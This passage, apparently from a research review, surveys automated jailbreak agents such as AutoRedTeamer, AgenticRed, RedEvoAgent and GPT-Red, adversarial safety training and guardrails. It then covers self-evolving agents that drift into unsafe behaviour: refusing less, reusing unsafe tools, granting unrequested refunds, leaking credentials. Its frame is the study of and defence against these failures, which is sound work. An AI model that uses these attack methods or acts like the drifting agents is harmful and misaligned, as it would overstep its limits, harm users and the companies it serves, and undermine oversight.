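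Even with a perfect judge, a method that gets more attempts has an advantage. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31%. The first could submit the most promising of 392 answers to each request, while the second had only one answer per request.

They also tested what an attacker can achieve by sending the same plain request repeatedly. With highly random sampling, Llama 2 7B gave at least one answer that the judge counted as harmful within 50 tries for 83% of 160 requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, though with a slightly different judge. Some of the requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, so the 83% overstates the danger. The result still shows that a new attack needs to beat a retry baseline, as Reflexion did.

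A fair baseline for AutoDAN-Turbo would have the attacker write a new prompt for every attempt without using the library. Repeating the plain request would be too weak a baseline because Liu and colleagues turned off the randomness in the target's answers, so the same prompt should get the same reply each time.

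## Later red-teaming agents and the defences trained against them

AutoDAN-Turbo learns descriptions of ways to phrase a request. Later red-teaming agents also learn which published attack methods to combine, how to organize a whole attack, or what general advice to follow. Some developers now train models against attackers that keep learning, because a model trained only on known attacks can still fail against new ones.

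### What the newer agents learn

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that adds newly published attack methods to its toolbox. One part searches recent research papers, chooses promising methods, writes code for them and tries them on a small set of requests. If a method succeeds on fewer than 30% of these, the agent revises the method's code. The toolbox began with four methods devised by people, and the agent added eight. A second part attacks the target and keeps a memory of how often each method and combination of methods has worked and how many queries it needed.

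*AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) redesigns the whole attacking program. GPT-5 reads an archive of earlier programs with their scores and writes three new ones. The system tests each new program on 16 requests, then tests the best one on 50 more and adds it to the archive. The cycle runs for ten generations, and the programs share a record of prompts that worked or failed. One run costs $500 to $1,000, nearly all for computer time.

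*RedEvoAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) condenses an agent's experience into a single readable skill, much like a SKILL.md file. The agent has seven attack methods as tools. The program first measures how well each tool works alone on practice requests, then lets the agent combine them. After a success, the program credits the tool used immediately before it, since a tool could otherwise look effective merely because the agent uses it often. A stronger model then revises the skill, and the program keeps a revision only if it scores higher on a separate set of requests.

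### Results against other attacks

Zhou, Wu and colleagues tested AutoRedTeamer on 240 HarmBench requests. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Target | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN-Turbo | AutoRedTeamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60 | 60 | 67 | 82 |
| GPT-4o | 53 | 66 | 76 | 69 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 81 | 88 | 96 | 96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 5 | 2 | 28 |

AutoRedTeamer beat AutoDAN-Turbo on two of the four models. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single prompt written by a human expert already scored 14%, and that prompt was in the toolbox from the start. AutoRedTeamer took 82 queries to set up, compared with about 60,000 for AutoDAN-Turbo's library. Once the library was built, AutoDAN-Turbo needed fewer queries per request on every target except Claude.

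AgenticRed evolved its programs against three small open models. On HarmBench, it scored 96% on Llama 2 7B, 98% on Llama 3 8B and 100% on Qwen3-8B, compared with 36%, 62% and 83% for AutoDAN-Turbo. The program evolved against Llama 2 7B also worked on newer models without adjustment, scoring 100% on GPT-5.1, 88% on GPT-5.2 and 48% on Claude Haiku 4.5. X-Teaming, an attack that spreads over several turns of conversation, scored 95.5%, 75.5% and 47.5% on the same models. The X-Teaming scores come from another paper, so small differences between the two attacks mean little.

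A score of 100% probably overstates AgenticRed's success. When five people checked 200 of the answers, they rejected about 9% of those the judge had accepted. The programs can also consult a judge during an attack and stop once it accepts an answer, so each check is another chance for the judge to accept one wrongly. But AgenticRed keeps much of its lead under a different judge. On the stricter StrongREJECT scale, it scored 0.58 on Llama 2 7B, compared with 0.12 for AutoDAN-Turbo.

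RedEvoAgent attacks agents that can take actions, which makes a successful jailbreak more dangerous. Its targets were Claude Code and Codex, running MiniMax-M2.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Qwen3.5-35B. On one benchmark, Agent Security Bench (ASB), 63% to 97% of requests succeeded without any attack, which leaves little room to measure an attack's effect. AgentHarm, which gives partial credit for harmful tasks, is more informative. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Claude Code, RedEvoAgent scored 74.3% on AgentHarm, compared with 47.7% for the plain requests, 37.5% for RedCodeAgent and 45.5% for MAJIC, the last two being other adaptive attackers.

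### Memory, a stronger model or more attempts

Two of the three studies also tested the agent without its memory. The next table shows percentages for the agent with memory, the agent without it, and the best tool tested alone.

| Agent, benchmark and target | Without memory | With memory | Best single tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRedTeamer, HarmBench, GPT-4o | 43 | 69 | 53 |
| RedEvoAgent, ASB, MiniMax-M2.5 in Claude Code | 77.5 | 93.2 | 91.8 |
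| RedEvoAgent, ASB, MiniMax-M2.5 in Codex | 80.8 | 92.8 | 81.1 |
| RedEvoAgent, AgentHarm, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Claude Code | 34.3 | 74.3 | 67.9 |

Memory helped in every row, and extra attempts can't explain the gains. AutoRedTeamer used 16 queries with its memory and 24 without it. RedEvoAgent had a 20-step limit in both cases, and on ASB with MiniMax-M2.5 in Claude Code it made 1.8 tool calls per request with the skill and 3.0 without it.

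However, the agents without memory did worse than their best single tool in all four rows, so much of what they learned may have been which tool to prefer. Other ablations support this. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues left out the measurements of each tool, RedEvoAgent's score in the second row fell from 93.2% to 76.9%, about the same as with no skill. Leaving out the records of its attempts lowered the score only to 85.0%. Similarly, using one fixed pair of AutoRedTeamer's methods on every request scored 83% on Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 82% for the full agent. Zhou, Wu and colleagues found this pair by testing ten combinations, so its score may be slightly inflated, but a single recommendation could apparently replace most of the memory.

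A stronger model also contributes to RedEvoAgent's results. GPT-4o mini carries out the attacks with and without the skill, but Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra writes the skill. The skill also works for other attackers. Without revision, it raised Qwen3-4B's score on ASB from 83.3% to 90.6%.

The rule for accepting revisions isn't fully reliable. In one AgentHarm test, it accepted a revision that raised the score on the 20 validation tasks from 18.5% to 28.1% but lowered the final test score from 28.8% to 20.8%. The selection step in Ren's experiments also accepted a change that made results worse.

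AgenticRed's ablations show that the designer and the starting archive matter, but none of them removes the system's memory. The programs improved only slightly when DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5 as the designer. Without the better of the two human-written starting programs, the search made no progress after the second generation.

AgenticRed's success also comes partly from making more attempts. Across seven newer models, the program evolved against Llama 2 7B succeeded on 85% of requests and averaged 324 queries per success. A program evolved against Qwen3-8B succeeded on 70% and averaged 49. A fair comparison of AgenticRed with AutoDAN-Turbo would give both the same number of queries.

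### Why a fixed test overstates safety

Developers usually find prompts that break the model, train it to refuse them, and then test it again. If the second test uses the same attacks, a low success rate may show only that the model has learned to recognize them. A real attacker can change its approach after a refusal.

AutoRedTeamer's results show that testing a defence against only one fixed attack method can make it look much stronger than it is. One defence, which adds specially optimized text to the prompt, lowered PAIR's success rate on Llama 3.1 70B from 60% to 7%. The same defence lowered AutoRedTeamer's success rate only from 82% to 39%.

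In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of learning from that of extra attempts. They tested a version of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had hardened with latent adversarial training, which changes the model's internal representations. Six known attacks succeeded against it about 7% of the time. An attacker with eight tries per request succeeded on 39% of requests before any training, and on 60% after training against a different model. The extra tries may explain much of the increase from 7% to 39%, but the further rise to 60% came from learning.

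### Training the defender against a learning attacker

Wang, Qin and colleagues then alternately trained an attacker and a defender. The attacker starts with strategies that GPT-4o extracted from ten research papers. It revises its failed attempts and trains on the successful ones. The defender, another hardened version of Llama 3 8B, then trains on ordinary conversations and on refusals of the prompts that worked. The table shows how often the attacker succeeded on 100 new requests, with eight tries at each.

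| Stage | Attack success rate, % |
|---|---|
| Before training | 55 |
| Attacker learns | 73 |
| Defender learns | 4 |
| Attacker learns again | 9 |
| Defender learns again | 7 |

The final rate of 7% is probably too low, because the attacker was not adapted to the last version of the defender. The attacker's previous adaptation had raised the rate from 4% to 9%.

After one round, the six attacks the defender had trained on almost never worked, but one it hadn't trained on still succeeded 96% of the time. A second round cut that to 38%. These figures come from a simple rule that may count harmless answers as successes, though, and a language-model judge had found that even the original defender resisted most of these attacks. Four other attacks left out of the training succeeded less than 4% of the time from the start, so they provide little evidence of its effect.

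Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, had both sides learn at the same time. Unlike AutoDAN-Turbo, their attacker has no library, and what it learns goes into the model's weights. One model plays both roles. As the attacker, it rewrites a request, and as the defender, it answers. If r is a judge's score for the answer, from −1 for harmful to 1 for safe and helpful, the game is

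min_A max_D E[r(prompt, answer)],

where A is the attacker's policy and D the defender's. A plain refusal scores zero, so the defender can always get at least zero. If some prompt still led to a negative score, the attacker would switch to it. At a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing alone, every answer must therefore score at least zero. This guarantee is only as good as the judge, and real training isn't certain to reach an equilibrium.

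If every request were harmful, the defender could do well by refusing everything. To prevent this, half of the starting requests are harmless. The attacker makes these look suspicious, and the defender loses reward if it refuses them. The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B, in percent.

| | Original model | Trained on fixed attacks | Trained with a learning attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | 74.2 | 50.5 | 37.2 |
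| Harmful answers, HarmBench | 13.1 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| Harmless but suspicious requests answered | 99.2 | 98.8 | 96.9 |

Training the model against an attacker that was also learning made it safer than training it on fixed attacks, and the greater variety of attacks may be one reason. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86% of its attacks, but when the defender learned too, no tactic made up more than 30%.

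The protection extended unevenly to attacks not used in training. PAIR's success rate on Qwen2.5-14B fell from 21.8% to 10.8%, but X-Teaming's fell only from 76% to 66%. Each attack in the training game is a single prompt and answer, which may explain why the model remained vulnerable to attacks over longer conversations.

### The cost in needless refusals

Training with a learning attacker made the Qwen2.5 models refuse one to three more of every hundred harmless requests that look suspicious. The share that Llama 3.1 8B answered fell from 98.4% to 93.6%. The drop was much larger, from 99.2% to 80.6%, for a version of Llama whose safety training had been removed beforehand.

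Other defences can cause far more needless refusals. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, Llama 3.1 8B answered 92.4% before latent adversarial training and 0.4% after it. With Liu, Jiang and colleagues' method, it answered about 95%. A low attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the model refuses harmless questions.

Wang, Qin and colleagues included XSTest in the defender's training, so they couldn't use it as an independent test of needless refusals. They also tested other abilities. The average over all the tests barely changed, but accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 75.4% to 68.5%, and the score for following instructions fell from 60.1% to 54.1%.

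Training both the attacker and the defender also took Liu, Jiang and colleagues 44% to 48% longer than training against fixed attacks, but the difference disappeared when they added ordinary conversations to both kinds of training.

### A guardrail that remembers its checks

A defence can also keep its experience as text. *AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) is a guardrail, a separate program that examines each action an agent proposes and can block it. Before an agent moves a file, for example, AGrail can check whether the move would overwrite another file. It stores such checks in memory by type of action.

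AGrail refines a library of safety checks as it runs. When a similar action comes up, one language model retrieves the stored checks and revises, merges or adds to them. A second model carries them out, using software tools if necessary, and deletes any that are wrong, redundant or likely to block legitimate work.

On Safe-OS, a set of tasks for agents that operate a computer, AGrail with Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped every prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent will read. Two other kinds of attack succeeded 5% of the time or less, and AGrail blocked 4.4% of harmless actions. On another benchmark, attacks hidden in web pages still succeeded 17% of the time on average.

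Luo, Dai and colleagues based the Safe-OS attacks on ones that had worked against GPT-4 agents. None of these attacks adapted to AGrail, so the perfect score, like any result on a fixed test, doesn't show how well AGrail would resist adaptive attacks. An attacker that could observe which actions AGrail blocked might find one that its stored checks miss.

### OpenAI's automated attackers

AI companies now test their own products with attackers that learn. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained with reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in the company's browser agent so that staff could patch them. The browser agent can click and type on a user's behalf, so a hidden instruction on a web page could make it act against that user.

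In July 2026, OpenAI described GPT-Red, an internal model that attacks the company's other models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that GPT-Red trains together with a variety of defender models. GPT-Red earns rewards for successful attacks, while the defenders earn rewards for resisting those attacks and still finishing their tasks. Rewarding finished tasks should discourage the defenders from refusing to work.

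According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers. In one test, it attacked an AI-run vending machine at OpenAI's office, changing prices and cancelling other people's orders. GPT-Red can make far more attempts than people can, so the 71-point difference in success rates doesn't show how much better its individual attacks are.

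OpenAI uses GPT-Red's attacks to train its public models. The Hacker News (2026) reports that, on a benchmark of direct prompt injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5, a model from four months earlier. The two models may differ in other ways, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red. A newly trained attacker would also be a stronger test than a fixed benchmark.

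### Whether to publish attack libraries

Published attacks help defenders. Wang, Qin and colleagues started their training with ten published papers. AutoRedTeamer scored 82% on Llama 3.1 70B with all its methods and 75% with only the human-devised ones. Without published attacks, small developers and independent researchers would have to rediscover the same weaknesses themselves.

The same material helps attackers, and the newer agents make it easier to use. An attacker could run AgenticRed's finished programs against models the programs were never tuned for. RedEvoAgent's skill is a short text that even a small model can follow, and the skill it learned on Claude Code also improved attacks on Codex.

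Researchers have handled this problem in different ways. Zhou, Wu and colleagues told the affected companies about every weakness before publication. Yuan, Nöther and colleagues plan to release their code, their best attacking programs and a collection of failed prompts, though they accept that automation could make sophisticated attacks easier to develop. OpenAI has kept GPT-Red internal. Private warnings work best for models that a company hosts, since it can update them for everyone. They help less with open-weight models, because the developer can't patch copies that people have already downloaded.

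Liu, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks could work on less secure models. Like Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, they conclude that the benefits outweigh the risks, but neither team measures how much its work would help a real attacker. If researchers keep an attack secret, however, outsiders can't rerun it to verify its success rate.

One compromise is to publish the method and scores but give the working library only to developers and trusted testers. This would slow some attackers, but perhaps not for long, since AutoRedTeamer can already turn a published description into working code.

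## How accumulated experience can make an agent less safe

An agent can become less safe without anyone attacking it. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use the term misevolution for harmful changes in an agent's behavior caused by its own learning. They studied agents that changed their weights, memory, tools or workflow (the arrangement of steps that leads to an answer). The feedback measured success at ordinary tasks, so a change could look like progress while making the agent more dangerous.

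### Four ways to learn something harmful

The first way experience can make an agent less safe is through training that changes its weights. In a method called Absolute Zero, a model writes coding tasks for itself, solves them and trains on the results, earning a reward for correct solutions. Qwen2.5 models trained this way gave more harmful answers, although their practice data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Their safety declined gradually over 200 training steps. After training on computer tasks it had recently failed, another agent stopped refusing harmful instructions and began to click on phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords.

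Memory can have a similar effect with the weights unchanged. SE-Agent, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, practised on the software problems in SWE-Bench Verified and saved the strategies that helped. Shao and colleagues tested it on 160 requests for malicious code before and after this practice. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4% when the saved strategies were in its prompt. The share of successful attacks rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, so many of the requests it stopped refusing didn't lead to harmful code.

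Agents can also build unsafe tools. One agent wrote a tool to remove personal details, such as names and phone numbers, from customer records. The tool worked, so the agent saved it and later used it on medical records, where it left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients. In 25 pairs of tasks designed to test such reuse, eight models behaved unsafely on the second task 65.5% of the time on average. About half of these failures came from a flawed tool, and the rest from careless use of a sound one.

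For the workflow route, a program searched for the arrangement of steps that solved the most HumanEval problems. The best arrangement generated three answers and combined them in a final step. This improved programming performance, but the refusal rate on malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The final step tended to favor the most detailed answer, which could also be the most harmful.

Extra attempts may explain most of this drop. If the model has a 36.3% chance of refusing on each attempt, it refuses on all three about 4.8% of the time (0.363³). This is a rough estimate because real requests differ in difficulty, but it suggests that refusals could drop without the model becoming more willing to help with malware.

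### The refunds nobody requested

Shao and colleagues give the example of a service agent that learns to offer refunds to customers who haven't asked for them. The agent saves its past actions with the customers' ratings and looks up similar cases when a new customer writes. A refund usually pleases the customer, so the rating records a success even if the company had no reason to pay.

One study simulated 100 rounds of customer service with Qwen2.5-72B, testing the agent on ten queries after every ten rounds. The agent's behavior was stable at first, then suddenly became much less safe at round 60. According to the logs, the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. It then adopted the rule that refunds lead to high ratings. A single incident can therefore be enough to make an agent less safe, but this example doesn't show how often an agent would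 learn such a rule.

The main experiment doesn't answer that question either, because the researchers wrote the memories by hand. They created 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and feedback. Seven models made unsafe decisions in 71.8% of cases on average with these memories, and in none without them. In one medical case, a user had been shot, and the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

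### How far simple remedies restored safety

For most routes, Shao and colleagues tried adding a warning to the prompt. For memory, they told the agent to treat past experience as a reference and decide independently. The values in the table are percentages.

| Route | Measure | Before learning | After learning | With warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | malicious coding requests refused | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
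| Memory | unsafe decisions in the 40 cases | 0 | 71.8 | 51.4 |
| Workflow | malicious coding requests refused | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |
| Tools | malicious code projects refused | – | 7.3 | 69.0 |

The last row shows how well Qwen3-235B spotted hidden malicious code when deciding whether to turn each of 371 doctored software projects into a tool. It doesn't measure a change caused by learning. The warning helped most in this test, but the agent still accepted almost a third of the projects.

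The researchers tried to make the self-trained models safer with further safety training. This raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its level before self-training.

### Newer models on the same tests

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) repeated the memory and tool tests with 11 newer models. In the customer service cases, ten models acted unsafely 90% to 100% of the time with the biased memories and almost never without them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no unsafe decisions in any of the four fields. These results confirm that most models follow such memories, but the test again used prepared experiences and only 40 cases.

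The effects of the warnings varied widely across models and settings. With GPT-5.2, the rate of unsafe decisions fell from 100% to 0% in sales but stayed at 100% in customer service. Two models did worse in sales with the warning than without it.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored perfectly on the memory test but behaved unsafely in 40% of the tool-reuse cases, with or without a warning. Without a warning, the other models' rates ranged from 24% to 56%. The study reports a rate of zero before the agents could save tools, but it had to be zero because the measure counts only harm that involves a saved tool. A better baseline would have each agent write new code for the second task.

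### Feedback, copied actions or longer prompts

The refund example suggests that bad feedback causes the harm. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) supports this, finding that models quickly abandoned their safety constraints when violations repeatedly earned high rewards.

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of feedback from that of the memory's content. Nine models answered questions about subjects such as health and finance, using memories that mixed correct and misleading entries. In one version, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and criticized cautious answers. In the first round, an average of 76.2% of answers were unsafe in both versions. By the third round, the average had risen to 85.5% with the biased feedback, compared with 75.2% without it.

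Most of the harm from misleading memories therefore occurred before any feedback arrived. In the first round, these memories raised the unsafe rate by 35 to 42 points in the three models that Xie and colleagues also tested without memory. But on a second set of tasks, which involved tools, the two models compared were about as unsafe without memory as with it.

An agent can also become less safe when both its experience and its feedback are harmless. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had seven models learn only from ordinary web and household tasks, using AWM or ReasoningBank, and then gave them harmful tasks. With AWM, every model complied with harmful tasks more often on all three safety benchmarks.

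To test whether longer prompts were the cause, the researchers replaced the retrieved experience with extra system instructions of the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful browser tasks on which the attack succeeded, with ReasoningBank as the memory.

| Model | No experience | With experience | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
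| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Longer instructions had little effect, so most of the increase must come from the content of the experience. The stored successes show an agent how to complete tasks but not when to refuse them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also became less safe here, despite its perfect score with the biased customer service memories.

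However, part of the increase may come from greater ability. Zhao and colleagues examined cases in which experience had turned a safe outcome into an unsafe one. In 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the experience mainly fixed the format of the agent's output. In these cases, the agent had apparently been safe before only because it couldn't carry out the task.

A memory's length may matter more when it already contains an unsafe procedure. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested agents whose saved notes included procedures that exposed passwords or other credentials, then added up to 20,000 tokens of harmless notes about unrelated software work. All four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, exposed credentials more often as the memory grew. GPT-5.4's rate reached 10% (two of the 20 test tasks) on one platform and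 30% (six of 20) on another.

The extra notes may have distracted the models from their safety instructions. Many of the notes were also about configuration files and services, which may have made access to credentials seem routine. Adding the same amount of text on an unrelated subject, such as cooking, would help tell these explanations apart.

### Whether harmless experience is enough

In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found much less harm from harmless experience. Their agents alternated between malicious tasks and related ordinary ones, saving skills as they worked. The agents then started a new session with only ordinary tasks, keeping only their skill library. In that session, a saved procedure for setting up a software project might, for example, also send private settings to an outside address.

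The study tested 21 combinations of agent program and learning method, all using MiniMax-M2.7. Every combination wrote unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the new session. The average rate of harm in that session was 13.1%, but it fell to 1.5% when harmless practice tasks replaced the malicious ones.

This is compatible with the results of Zhao and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. An agent that has practised only on harmless tasks may comply more often with a harmful request, yet still handle an ordinary one safely. The 1.5% figure is also an average. In another experiment with two of the combinations, harm was already 16.0% before any malicious practice and rose to 35.3% after three malicious tasks. *TAME* (2026) likewise found that when agents learned from harmless tasks, their trustworthiness sometimes declined and sometimes fluctuated, depending on the field.

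Harmless information can also cause harm when an agent uses it in the wrong context. Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe a medical office assistant that answers one diabetic patient's question with details from another patient's records. To measure such errors, they asked a fixed set of questions as the memory grew, and counted only violations that occurred with memory but not without it. They needed this control because the real emails in one test, from the energy company Enron, became more sensitive as the test went on, so violations rose even for an agent without memory.

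When the test questions stayed the same, the violation rate usually rose as the memory grew, even after the researchers shuffled the order of past interactions. Memory systems that searched widely through old material reached rates of about 30% to 50%, while one limited to recent material often stayed between 10% and 20%. These figures overstate the everyday risk because the researchers chose questions that had caused trouble in a pilot test. On a random sample of questions, the rates were lower but also rose as the memory grew.

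### Remedies that act on the memory

Letting the agent correct its memory is a more direct remedy than a warning. In the question-answering test by Xie and colleagues, safety instructions lowered the average unsafe rate in the first round from 76.2% to 55.5%. Adding web search and a tool for correcting entries lowered it to 38.3%. Because both were added at once, some of the benefit may be due to the search. In later rounds, most models became worse at identifying misleading entries.

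SafeEvolve, a method from Mao and colleagues, checks skills when the agent writes them and again when it uses them. One model marks unsafe steps, and another may delete or narrow those steps but can't add text. SafeEvolve also retires skills it links to harmful outcomes. The table shows results in the new session, averaged over two learning methods.

| Version | Harmful outcomes, % | Ordinary tasks completed, % |
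|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 21.3 | 53.3 |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0 | 40.7 |
| SafeEvolve with usefulness checks | 5.3 | 52.0 |
| Same controls, judging only usefulness | 8.0 | 72.0 |

The version in the last row had no information about safety, yet it achieved most of the reduction in harm and completed far more ordinary tasks. General quality control may therefore remove many unsafe skills. SafeEvolve's four-point lead over this version amounts to six of the 150 test tasks.

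When Zhao and colleagues included refusals of harmful tasks in GPT-4o's memory, attacks succeeded less often, but the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks.

### Whether people can keep a written memory safe

Written memory has a safety advantage over changed weights because a person can read a single note, such as one that links refunds to high ratings, and correct or delete it without changing the rest of the memory. A developer can undo changes to the weights by restoring an earlier version, but this discards everything the model has learned since.

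Reading every entry takes a lot of time, though. ReasoningBank accumulated 665 entries in the 400-task programming test described earlier. A reviewer who spent a minute on each would need about 11 hours to read them all, without checking the attempts they came from. Consolidating entries can shorten the list, but the reviewer then also has to check whether this removed an important condition.

Bad entries may also be hard to recognize. A language model rated how legitimate the unsafe steps in the skills studied by Mao and colleagues would look to a reviewer, and before any remedy they averaged 3.9 out of 5. *EvoSkill Injection* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) showed that outsiders can plant harmful lessons in several self-evolving agents, including Voyager and ExpeL. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that planted entries can become indistinguishable from legitimate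 ones as the agent's own behavior adapts to them.

Memory entries that are individually harmless can still make an agent less safe. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, successes of this kind made agents more compliant, and a reviewer would have had no obvious reason to delete any of them. Reviewers therefore also need to test the agent's behavior, for example by giving it the same risky requests with and without its memory after each major update.

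Automatic monitoring can reduce how much people have to read. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that examines the retrieved entries before the agent answers. It caught 97% to 98% of the violations in two office settings, but judging from its reported scores, roughly half or more of its warnings were false alarms, so people would still have to check many harmless cases.

Deleting a bad note may not remove its effects if the agent has already used it to write a skill or another lesson. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, surveyed 683 papers and found little evidence on how to repair entries based on a bad note, or on whether the problem returns when learning resumes. A record of where each entry came from would make the affected entries easier to find.

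Shao and colleagues recommend logging every change, keeping versions that have passed safety tests, and requiring human approval for high-stakes actions. They didn't test this combination, but it would reduce the need to find every bad lesson in advance. For instance, a person who had to approve large refunds could stop an unjustified payment without knowing which memory prompted it.
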